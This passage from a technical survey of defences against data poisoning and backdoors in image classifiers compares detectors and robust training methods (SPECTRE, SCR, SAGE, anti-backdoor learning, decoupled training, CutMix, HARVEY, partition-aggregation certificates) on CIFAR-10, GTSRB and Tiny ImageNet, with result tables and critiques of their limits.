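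A clever attacker can also spread the poison over several directions, for instance by stamping one pixel on half of the poisoned images and a different pixel on the other half, then using both pixels together later. SPECTRE's final score therefore combines directions:

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\text{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right)$$

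$\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, including the poison. With $\alpha=0$ every direction has equal weight, and with a very large $\alpha$ only the strongest one matters. In a two-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, 69 were missed with $\alpha=0$, 97 with the strongest direction alone, and 30 with $\alpha=4$, the value used throughout.

### When the poison doesn't stand apart

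All three methods assume that poisoned and clean images with the same label separate in feature space. It is reasonable to expect this for dirty-label poison, because a stamped truck labelled "aeroplane" still looks like a truck, and a network that can tell clean trucks from clean aeroplanes must represent them differently. In clean-label poison, a stamped aeroplane keeps its correct label, so only the trigger distinguishes it from clean aeroplanes.

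The assumption that poisoned and clean images form separate groups doesn't always hold. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* gives the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case in which they don't separate well. Later attackers designed poison whose feature vectors mix with those of clean images.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) retested the older detectors on four newer clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set and 10% of the target class). One is Narcissus. The other three are versions of Wicked Oddities, in which the attacker uses a familiar trigger but carefully chooses which images to poison. The table gives the attack success rate (%) after cleaning and retraining.

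| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Wicked Oddities, blended pattern | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 |
| Wicked Oddities, wave | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 |

Activation clustering had no effect on the Wicked Oddities attacks. Against Narcissus it worked, but clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.2%.

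### Rebuilding each image from clean ones

In *SCR* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues, a team led from Hefei University of Technology, add a clean reference set of 30 images per class. Their detector also starts by training a network on the suspect set, then measures how much of each image's feature vector a mixture of clean images could account for.

Take a suspect picture labelled "aeroplane", with feature vector $h_i$. SCR looks for the mixture of the 30 clean aeroplanes' vectors $h_j^{\text{ref}}$ that comes closest to it:

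$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|h_i-\sum_j \alpha_j h_j^{\text{ref}}\Big\|^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|^2,\qquad \alpha_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_j=1$$

The second term discourages relying on one reference alone. What the mixture can't reproduce is the residual:

$$e_i = h_i-\sum_j\alpha_j h_j^{\text{ref}}$$

Poisoned pictures all carry the trigger, so their residuals should share a shift in one direction. A large residual alone isn't suspicious, since 30 pictures can't cover every kind of aeroplane. A clean picture of a seaplane may also leave a large residual, but in a direction of its own.

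To look for that shift, SCR treats the residuals of each class as a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown point $u_c$:

$$(1-\pi_c)\,\mathcal N(0,I)+\pi_c\,\mathcal N(u_c,I)$$

SCR estimates $u_c$ and the share $\pi_c$ by alternately calculating how likely each image is to belong to the shifted cloud and recalculating the cloud from those probabilities. Natural variation can also produce a shift, so SCR compares the size of the shift across classes. It flags a class only if its shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the median deviation.

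In a flagged class, SCR scores each image by the length of its residual along $u_c$. To set a threshold, it rebuilds each clean reference from the other 29, scores the result in the same way, and takes a value about 2.5 standard deviations above the average reference score. It removes images in the flagged class that score above this threshold and keeps every image in unflagged classes.

The tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 (eight dirty-label and four clean-label), nine on CIFAR-100, and nine on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The figures are percentages averaged over the attacks.

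| Dataset | Poison found by SCR | Clean images wrongly flagged by SCR | Poison found by the best of eight other detectors | Attack success after SCR and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.71 | 1.96 | 85.95 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.87 | 0.43 | 68.82 | 0.08 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.81 | 0.23 | 87.00 | 0.12 |

SCR found at least 98.2% of the poisoned images in every setting. Randomly removing the same number of images from each class left average attack success at 60% to 94%, so shrinking the target class alone doesn't explain the result.

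Each component of SCR improves detection. When Yang and colleagues replaced the tailored mixture with the plain average of the class's references, the share of poison found on Tiny ImageNet fell to 44%. When they scored images by the total length of the residual, regardless of its direction, they found only 16% of the poison on CIFAR-100. Without the comparison between classes, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of clean images.

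### Why SPECTRE did badly in the same tests

On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE was the best of the eight rival defences. On the other two datasets it found only about 66% of the poison, although Yang and colleagues had given it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

The amount of poison probably explains much of the drop. Each class in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images. A dirty-label attacker who poisons 1% of Tiny ImageNet moves about 1,000 images into the target class, where they outnumber the clean ones two to one. With BadNets poison at this rate, SPECTRE removed 50.8% of the poisoned images (about 508) and 0.50% of the clean ones (about 495, nearly every clean image in the class). This is likely because SPECTRE detects a minority that differs from the majority, and the clean images were the minority in this class.

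SCR avoids this mistake because its references show which group is clean, though simply counting labels would also expose an attack this heavy. The gap between SCR and SPECTRE is much narrower on CIFAR-10, where 1% poison is a small minority of the target class. SPECTRE found 94.8% of the BadNets poison and 99.8% of the blended poison, while SCR found 98.2% and 100%.

### What a 2% false positive rate costs

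Take a training set of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 99.5% of the poison and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes about 498 poisoned images and 0.02 × 49,500 = 990 clean ones. Only a third of the discarded images are poison. In general, if a share $r$ of the set is poison, and the detector catches a share $t$ of the poison and wrongly flags a share $q$ of the clean images, then the poisoned share of what it removes is

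$$\frac{rt}{rt+(1-r)q}$$

With 50 poisoned images instead of 500, the same detector still discards about 1,000 clean images, and only 5% of the images it discards are poisoned. With no poison, every image it discards is clean. SCR's comparison between classes helps most when there is no poison. On the original, unpoisoned versions of all three datasets, SCR flagged no class and removed no images.

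SCR removes images only from the classes it flags, so losing 990 of 50,000 images matters more than it would if they came evenly from all classes. If the target class was the only one flagged, SCR's average rate of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 means that it discarded about a fifth of that class's clean images. The much lower rates on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 0.43% and 0.23%, correspond to more than 40% of the class. The threshold should remove only about 1% of clean images, but SCR fits the shift direction to the suspect images themselves, which can inflate their scores relative to those of the references. For one attack on Tiny ImageNet, the rate was 0.56%. A whole class makes up only 0.5% of that set, so SCR must have flagged a second class in at least some runs.

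These losses had little effect on overall accuracy, which after cleaning and retraining stayed within 0.4 points of that of a network trained on the original clean data. Accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than after removing exactly the poisoned images. That is a modest loss for closing a backdoor, though an owner who cares most about one class, such as stop signs, may consider it too large.

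### How far the SCR results reach

SCR assumes one target class. If an attacker plants a backdoor in every class, as in the BadNets attack that raised each digit's label by one, every class may show a shift, so none would stand out from the median. The detector could then leave all the poisoned images in the training set. Yang and colleagues name attacks with several target classes as future work.

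The main comparison also includes only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this rule excluded three clean-label attacks, including Turner and colleagues' adversarial noise and Barni and colleagues' wave. A backdoor that succeeds half the time can still be dangerous, and it may leave a fainter shift. Most of the poison that the 2018 scoring method missed came from weaker backdoors, so high detection rates for strong attacks can't be assumed to hold for weak ones.

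The number of clean reference images needed grows with the number of classes. At 30 per class, CIFAR-10 needs 300, CIFAR-100 needs 3,000 and Tiny ImageNet needs 6,000. For the latter two, that is 6% of the training set. Detection was worse with very few references per class, and the gains from adding more levelled off at around 30.

### Starting from known poison

SAGE needs far fewer verified images, but two of them must be poisoned. For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues use 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes, plus two confirmed poisoned images from the class that the attacker altered.

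They also drop the first step of the usual procedure. Instead of training on the suspect set, they train a network on CIFAR-100 to place pictures of the same class close together. In each round, it has to predict the class of some pictures from their similarity to others whose labels it knows. The finished network then compares each suspect image with the 22 verified ones and computes

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

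Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between suspect image $i$ and verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes every image that scores 0.5 or more. An image equally similar to all 22 verified images scores 2/22, about 0.09. For a score of 0.5, the two poisoned images must have, on average, ten times the weight of the 20 clean ones. Checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

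The main tests used three targeted clean-label attacks: feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. SAGE found an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and removed 769 to 995 images in total. Of the removed images, 35% to 51% were clean, a smaller share than in the 2% example above. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

After cleaning, the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. For gradient matching, the comparison with the undefended network is hard to trust. With pixel changes of up to 8 levels, the undefended network had a clean accuracy of 94.9%, while the networks trained with defences had 87.9% to 90.4%. One of those defences, deep k-nearest neighbours, flags images whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours in feature space. It removed only 205 of the 50,000 images, including 19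 of the 500 poisoned ones, yet accuracy fell by five points and attack success dropped from 75% to 10%. Removing so few images can hardly have caused those drops. The defended and undefended networks probably also differed in some other part of their training, which may have weakened the attack by itself. The counts of poisoned images found are better evidence for SAGE because they don't depend on this comparison.

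SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Against Narcissus, it left an attack success rate of 13%, slightly worse than SPECTRE. Against the three Wicked Oddities attacks, it left rates of 27%, 46% and 34%, lower than activation clustering or SPECTRE, and clean accuracy stayed at 94% or more. These are large reductions, but a trigger that works a third of the time still gives an attacker a usable backdoor. The FLARE detector lowered attack success on the same three attacks to between 7% and 10%, but clean accuracy was only 46% to 55%.

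The number 22 also understates the work. If 1% of the set is poison, an inspector who picks images at random has to examine 200 on average to come across two poisoned ones, and must then recognise them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images with altered pixels but correct labels. At that rate, finding two would take about 1,400 inspections. SAGE is therefore most useful to a defender who already has a lead, such as an investigation that has traced some images to a malicious source.

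The clean examples must also be chosen carefully. When the researchers picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. They did not test SAGE with a poisoned image among the "clean" ones, but in the same annotator study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made another detector do worse than chance. An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, so that two known ones reveal little about the others. Han and colleagues consider this the more basic threat to their method but did not test it.

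### Borrowing detectors for adversarial examples

In *Defense against data poisoning attacks in robot vision systems* (*Frontiers of Computer Science*, 2026), Chu, Fu and colleagues study the networks that robots use to recognise objects and find their way. They adapt tools made for a different attack, adversarial examples, and report that poisoned images resemble adversarial examples in where they lie in feature space and in how sensitive they are to small alterations of the network, called mutations.

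One example is the well-known detector of adversarial examples in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). It runs the network on an image and two simplified copies, one with fewer colour levels and one smoothed. If the output for either copy differs from the output for the original by more than a set limit, the detector flags the image as adversarial. Simplifying an image tends to remove fine, calculated noise, while a dog in an ordinary photograph remains recognisable.

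According to Chu and colleagues, their improved detectors protect against various kinds of poisoning and often do better than defences designed for poisoning. This is plausible for feature-collision poison, which also depends on faint, calculated pixel changes, but less obvious for a stamped trigger. Reducing the number of colour levels leaves a white square white, so it would barely change a BadNets image or the network's output for it.

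## Can a sound network be trained on a poisoned set?

A detector has to find nearly all the poison, because a few dozen missed images can be enough to create a backdoor. A defender who runs the training can also change how the network learns, so that the poison loses its effect even if much of it stays in the set. Most such methods don't need a clean reference set.

### Unlearning what the network learns first

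Li and Liu's analysis of training as a race predicts that a network learns a strong trigger before it learns the natural features. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) bases a defence on this difference. The team, which is not the one that hid text in pictures, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's training set with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss. The loss always fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data.

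Simply deleting the images with a low early loss is unreliable. The averages hide some poisoned images with a high loss, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits too long, many clean images have a low loss as well. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap by training with a different objective for the first 20 passes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i$$

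Here $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss of image $i$, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. While an image's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. The researchers call this local gradient ascent. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, about 0.61, for the labelled class, so clean images tend to stay near that level.

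Poisoned images get past the barrier, probably because an image that the network already fits well has little effect on training. Once the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to a poisoned image's label, the reversed training barely lowers it.

The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. In a BadNets test with a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 were poisoned, compared with only 26% under the ordinary loss.

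By this time the network has learned the backdoor, and 4,500 poisoned images are still in the rest of the set. After 60 passes of ordinary training to restore clean accuracy, the defender spends the last 20 passes minimising

$$\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i\in D_c}\ell_i-\frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{i\in D_b}\ell_i$$

$D_b$ contains the 500 isolated images and $D_c$ the other 49,500. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated images (global gradient ascent), which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

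Each sum is an average over its own group, so one isolated image counts as much as 99 of the others. The 4,500 poisoned images in $D_c$ have a combined weight of 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09, against 1 for the isolated ones. This helps explain how 500 images can undo a backdoor that 4,500 others reinforce. When the researchers instead deleted the 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time.

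The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at two poisoning rates, each measured over the whole training set. The isolation rate was 1% throughout.

| Attack | 10% poison, undefended / defended | 1% poison, undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 3.0 | 99.5 / 3.0 |
| Trojan | 100 / 3.8 | 97.1 / 3.2 |
| Blended pattern | 100 / 16.2 | 99.5 / 8.6 |
| Dynamic (a different trigger in each image) | 100 / 18.5 | 99.9 / 13.4 |
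| Wave (Barni and colleagues) | 99.5 / 0.1 | 62.1 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial noise (Turner and colleagues) | 99.8 / 0.0 | 54.4 / 0.0 |

The last two attacks use correct labels, so poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 would mean altering every picture in the target class. The 1% figures are more realistic for them.

Over ten attacks at the 10% rate, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, against 83.6% for the undefended poisoned networks and 89.1% for a network trained on clean data. The small gain over the undefended networks may come from data augmentation, which Li and colleagues used only for the defended ones. Augmentation can also weaken a trigger, so the comparison may slightly overstate the defence's effect.

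The method isolates 1% of the images whether or not the set contains poison. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. But if the set contains fewer than 500 poisoned images, some of the isolated images must be clean. Li and colleagues didn't test rates below 1%.

### When early fitting is not enough

With this method, the composite attack, which builds its trigger by mixing ordinary image features, still succeeded 29.8% of the time. Attacks using blended patterns also succeeded 24.6% of the time on GTSRB and 21.4% on part of ImageNet. Li and colleagues suspect that a pattern blended into the background resembles natural variation and is harder to isolate. That can't be the whole explanation, because Barni and colleagues' wave pattern also covers the background, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.1%.

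The defence reduced the success rates of the wave, feature collision and another feature-space attack to 0.1% or less, even though the network took longer to reach a low loss on their poisoned images. The loss on those images still fell faster than the loss on clean images.

Very heavy poisoning was a bigger problem. With 70% of the set poisoned, attacks using blended patterns still succeeded 62% of the time, and those using dynamic triggers 69%. At this level of poisoning, the poison left in $D_c$ has a weight of 0.7 in the weighting above, instead of 0.09. Li and colleagues reply that nobody should train on such a set. They leave open the more worrying possibility that an attacker could design poison whose loss stays high in the early passes.

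*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) reran the method with other networks, using the best $\gamma$ for each attack. A blended-pattern attack still succeeded 97.7% of the time on GTSRB with a ResNet-18, and 99.99% of the time on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-34. The paper promotes a rival method, but tuning $\gamma$ gave this one a fair chance.

In China, Xiao, Ding and Zhang built a staged defence on the same two kinds of gradient ascent, which they described in *Segmented Backdoor Defense Based on Local Gradient and Global Gradient Ascent* (*Journal of Applied Sciences*, 2023).

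### Learning the pictures before the labels

A dirty-label backdoor depends on the false label. Training on a stamped image of a truck labelled "aeroplane" moves its feature vector towards those of the aeroplanes, and so the network learns to detect the stamp. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes the labels while the network learns its features and brings them back in two later stages.

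In the first stage, the network learns from unlabelled pictures. The training program makes two altered copies of each picture by random cropping, colour changes and blurring. For copies $i$ and $j$ of the same picture, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij}=-\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}$$

The vectors $z$ represent the copies, $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the two copies of a picture resemble each other more than they resemble copies of other pictures. No term rewards the network for placing a stamped truck near the aeroplanes, so the truck should stay among the other trucks. The random changes also damage many triggers.

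In the second stage, the researchers freeze the filters and train only the classifier, using all the labels. Suppose 5% of CIFAR-10 is poison, drawn evenly from the nine classes other than "aeroplane". The training set then contains about 278 stamped trucks labelled "aeroplane" and 4,722 clean trucks labelled "truck". If the frozen features barely respond to the stamp, the classifier can't tell the two groups apart. It learns to label both "truck" because the clean trucks outnumber the stamped ones by 17 to 1, so the stamped trucks keep a high loss. Huang and colleagues treat the half of the training set with the lowest loss as trusted.

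In the third stage, the researchers retrain the whole network, using the original labels for the trusted images and the network's own guesses for the rest. They choose the trusted half again after every pass.

With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 1.0% for BadNets, from 98.3% to 1.7% for a blended pattern, and from 98.6% to 0.4% for WaNet, which warps images. Only 6 to 38 of the 2,500 poisoned images were in the trusted half. Clean accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.1 points, although the paper reports a loss of less than 2 points. On 30 ImageNet classes, the three attacks succeeded less than 0.4% of the time, and accuracy hardly changed.

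Most of the protection comes from learning the features without labels in the first stage. When Huang and colleagues used labels for that stage and kept the others, the attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. When they learned the features without labels but skipped the final retraining stage, the attacks succeeded 5% to 12% of the time and clean accuracy was about 82%. Retraining recovers about ten points of accuracy and removes most of the remaining backdoor.

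They also tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker trains a network on the same unlabelled pictures and uses it to design a trigger that covers the whole image and makes poisoned pictures cluster together in feature space. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without the defence and 1.0% of the time with it. The victim's network starts from different random weights, which probably makes the trigger much less effective.

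### Why correct labels are harder

Removing the labels can't separate a stamped picture of a bird labelled "bird" from the other bird pictures. Because the label is correct, the classifier fits it easily, and the resulting low loss can put the picture in the trusted half.

Huang and colleagues tested Turner and colleagues' adversarial-noise attack with a quarter of the target class poisoned. Among the 750 images of that class with the highest loss, 37% were poisoned, compared with 25% expected by chance and 98% for BadNets. Even so, the attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time after the full procedure, and only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned images entered the trusted half.

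The noise may have helped the defender by making the pictures harder to recognise. Huang and colleagues suggest that it scatters the poisoned pictures across feature space as if they came from different classes. They didn't test a correctly labelled attack without such noise. The target class, "cat", may also have helped. Networks often confuse cats with other classes, so few cat pictures, poisoned or clean, may have had a low enough loss to enter the trusted half.

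Zhao and Wressnegger got a very different result with "aeroplane" as the target class and half of that class poisoned. About half of the correctly labelled poison ended up in the trusted half, as it would by chance, and the attack succeeded every time.

Their rerun also casts doubt on the results for false labels. An attack using a blended cartoon pattern succeeded 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.7% in the original paper, although both teams used a ResNet-18 and a pattern strength of 10%. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned twice as many images, but Huang and colleagues had found that their own defence worked at poisoning rates of up to 20%. The rerun also used 1,000 training passes without labels instead of 100. The longer training may have taught the network to detect the pattern, but neither paper includes a test of this. Until somebody explains the difference, the original figures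 are a weak basis for relying on the method.

Training time is another obstacle. Zhao and Wressnegger found that decoupled training took 19 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with about half an hour for ordinary training. The original paper's shorter first stage would reduce the time considerably.

### Mixing and cutting pictures

Strong data augmentation, such as mixup or CutMix, is easier to add to an existing training program. Mixup uses the same weights for the two pictures and for their labels:

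$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

CutMix divides the label in proportion to the area of the pasted piece. A piece of 16 by 16 pixels covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture. If CutMix pastes the stamped corner of a truck labelled "aeroplane" onto a frog, the white square appears in a picture labelled 75% frog and 25% aeroplane. If it pastes a piece of the frog picture over the stamped corner instead, the picture has no square but is still labelled 75% aeroplane. Both cases weaken the association between the square and the label "aeroplane".

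Mixup does less to separate the trigger from the target label, because it scales both by the same factor. At $\lambda=0.75$, when a stamped truck labelled "aeroplane" is mixed with a frog, the square keeps three-quarters of its strength and the new label is 75% aeroplane.

This may explain the results in *DP-InstaHide* (2021). Mixup helped when only part of the target class carried a patch, but was a poor defence when every picture in the class carried one. CutMix worked in both cases. In the most aggressive setting, it lowered the attack success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%, which is still high enough to be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed close to that of a network trained on clean data.

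*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) reports that CutMix improved accuracy on held-out images by 9% in a backdoor test. The paper compares CutMix with differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on a training step and adds random noise. When Huang and colleagues applied differentially private training to CIFAR-10 with the three dirty-label attacks, clean accuracy fell from about 94% to between 44% and 53%, and the attacks still succeeded 15% to 40% of the time.

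Attackers can also poison unlabelled training data, and mixing images helps there too. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reports that a variant of CutMix reduced attack success to a low level when 0.5% and 1% of the data was poisoned. The variant worked even better when combined with a method that searches for poisoned images.

But augmentation mainly protects against poison that the attacker prepared without using augmentation, as Geiping and colleagues' results with gradient matching show. Type I poison may also remain effective after mixing.

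### Learning the backdoor in order to remove it

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, trains one network to be as thoroughly backdoored as possible and uses it to find the poisoned images. It then trains a second network on only the remaining images. They argue that a backdoor is easier to learn than the natural task, so a network that specialises in the backdoor should separate poisoned images from clean ones more reliably than a network that specialises in clean images.

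HARVEY starts with 20 passes of ordinary training and treats the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspects. It then trains a new network, the reference network, in 20 rounds:

1. The network trains for ten passes on the current selection of suspects.
2. It unlearns the images judged clean, by one pass of gradient ascent. This makes it worse at the natural task and leaves it more dependent on the trigger.
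3. The program divides the whole training set again. An image becomes a suspect if the network gives its label a probability above one half.
4. The half of the suspects with the lowest loss become the selection for the next round, along with a few images from any class that would otherwise be missing.

By the end, the reference network assigns so many images to the target class that many of that class's clean images also look suspicious. HARVEY therefore rechecks the suspicious images with the reference network from the first round, which can still partly perform the natural task, and returns those with a high loss to the clean set.

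HARVEY divides the images using the loss $C(1-p)$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the probability the network gives to an image's label. The threshold is $C/2$. Zhao and Wressnegger say this loss separates poison better than the usual $-\log p$, but only the threshold can make a difference, because both losses fall as $p$ rises and so rank the images in the same order. In the comparison, the threshold for the usual loss was 5, so an image counted as clean only if $p$ was below about 0.7%, and the program discarded too many clean images. A threshold of $\log 2$, about 0.69, would have given the same division as HARVEY's.

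The next table compares three defences in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests. Each cell gives the average attack success rate over six attacks, then clean accuracy, in per cent. The averages for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 are calculated from the six individual results, because the paper's summary rows don't match them.

| Data and network | No defence | Anti-backdoor learning | Decoupled training | HARVEY |
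|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small WideResNet | 99.5 / 89.6 | 5.5 / 82.8 | 39.3 / 69.3 | 1.2 / 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 / 93.8 | 11.9 / 88.6 | 68.8 / 91.8 | 0.8 / 93.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.8 / 97.3 | 34.8 / 93.3 | 33.3 / 92.0 | 0.0 / 96.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 99.9 / 57.0 | 17.0 / 47.2 | 100 / 51.4 | 0.1 / 57.1 |

HARVEY found 98.5% to 100% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but it also removed many clean ones. For BadNets, 56% of the removed images were poisoned. The set contained 5,000 poisoned images, so HARVEY also removed about 4,000 clean ones. Accuracy hardly suffered, and on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 it fell by 0.1 points. The whole procedure took 57 minutes, compared with 31 for ordinary training.

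Zhao and Wressnegger say that HARVEY keeps attack success below 2% in the worst case, but two results elsewhere in their paper are slightly higher. WaNet's success rate was 2.15% with the VGG11 design, and 2.57% when the attacker also filled part of the training set with copies of one clean picture. The copies form an easy group meant to divert the reference network from the poison.

In the main tests, poisoned images made up 10% of the training set when their labels were false, or at least half of the target class when their labels were correct. This much poison makes a backdoor easy to learn, which helps this method. The researchers report that the method also works at lower rates, but an attacker who needs only a handful of images would give the reference network much less to learn from.

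*Bab*, a 2023 workshop paper by Chen, Hong and colleagues at Zhejiang Gongshang and Chongqing universities, finds poisoned images by planting a second backdoor. The defender adds a weak trigger to about 10% of the images, assigns those images to a new class, and briefly trains ten networks, each on a random half of the modified set. The defender then stamps the weak trigger on every training image. All ten networks should classify a clean image as the new class. If an image also carries the attacker's stronger trigger, some networks should classify it as the attacker's target class, and the defender removes it.

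In tests of five attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the filtered sets contained less than 0.1% poison. On a set the size of CIFAR-10, that could be up to 50 images, about as many as Li and colleagues found sufficient for some attacks. When the attack had correct labels, increasing the number of networks beyond ten also removed more and more clean images.

### A vote that one image can hardly change

All these defences have been tested only against known attacks, so a new attack may defeat them. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that poison below a certain amount cannot change the network's answer for a given input.

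In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into $k$ parts that share no images and train a separate network on each. All $k$ networks vote on the class of a picture, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part by adding up its pixel values, dividing by $k$ and taking the remainder, so adding or deleting an image can't move any other image to a different part. They also fix the order of the images and the random starting weights, so that the same part always produces the same network. One added or deleted image therefore affects only one part, one network and at most one vote.

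Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class $c'$. If the attacker turns one vote for $c$ into a vote for $c'$, the winner loses one and its rival gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After $\rho$ changes to the training set, the lead is still at least

$$n_c-n_{c'}-2\rho$$

Class $c$ keeps its win if this is at least 0, or at least 1 when $c'$ has the lower number and would win a tie. Solving for $\rho$ and taking the most dangerous rival gives the certificate:

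$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets round down, and $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if $c'$ has the lower number and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture, with 31 votes for "frog", 12 for "cat" and 7 spread over other classes. "Cat" would win a tie because it has the lower class number in CIFAR-10, so the certificate is (31 − 12 − 1)/2 = 9. If nine added images each turn a frog vote into a cat vote, "frog" still wins 22 to 21. A tenth could make "cat" win 22 to 21.

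Altering an image counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the original and adding a new version, perhaps in a different part. A certificate of nine changes therefore covers only four altered images.

The proof also applies to backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool the networks when they are trained on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this condition explicitly.

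### How small the guarantees are

Certified accuracy at a given number of changes is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least that size. The table lists the number of changes at which this share falls to 50%.

| Data | Networks | Added or deleted images | Clean accuracy of the vote (%) | Average accuracy of one network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
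| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9 | 77.0 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4 | 49.5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.2 | 73.9 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.9 | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7 | 35.2 |

With $k$ networks, no certificate can exceed $k/2$, so a large certificate needs many networks. But adding networks leaves fewer images for each. On CIFAR-10, each network trains on about 1,000 images when there are 50 networks, and on about 200 when there are 250. With too few images, the networks make so many mistakes that they no longer agree, and the certificates shrink again. With 1,000 networks, clean accuracy was 44.5%, below the 50% needed for an entry in the table.

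The best setting for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 70.2%, while an ordinary ResNet-18 exceeds 90%. In return, half of the test images are guaranteed safe from up to nine added images, or 0.018% of the training set. A typical backdoor experiment with a 1% poisoning rate uses 500 images, about 55 times as many. An altered image counts as two changes, so the watermarked poison of Shafahi and colleagues, which needed about 50 altered images, made about 100 changes. The guarantee does cover the very smallest attacks, such as that of Wu and colleagues, which altered two images and so made four changes. However, a picture with a trigger may have a smaller certificate than the unaltered test pictures in the table.

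The certificate assumes that a single poisoned image can control a whole network, but real attacks usually need more. If an attacker adds 500 images and they spread evenly over 50 parts, each network receives ten. The backdoors in Li and Liu's experiments needed at least 80 poisoned images in one training set, so the vote may well stop many attacks that the certificate doesn't cover. However, their experiments had only two classes, and stronger attacks can succeed with fewer images.

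The guarantees are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn its features from all the pictures, without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the training set. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.0%, and the guarantee for half of the test images covered up to 392 false labels. That is more than the roughly 45 in Xu and colleagues' smallest label-only attack, but fewer than the 1,500 that Dey and Islam used to reproduce FLIP.

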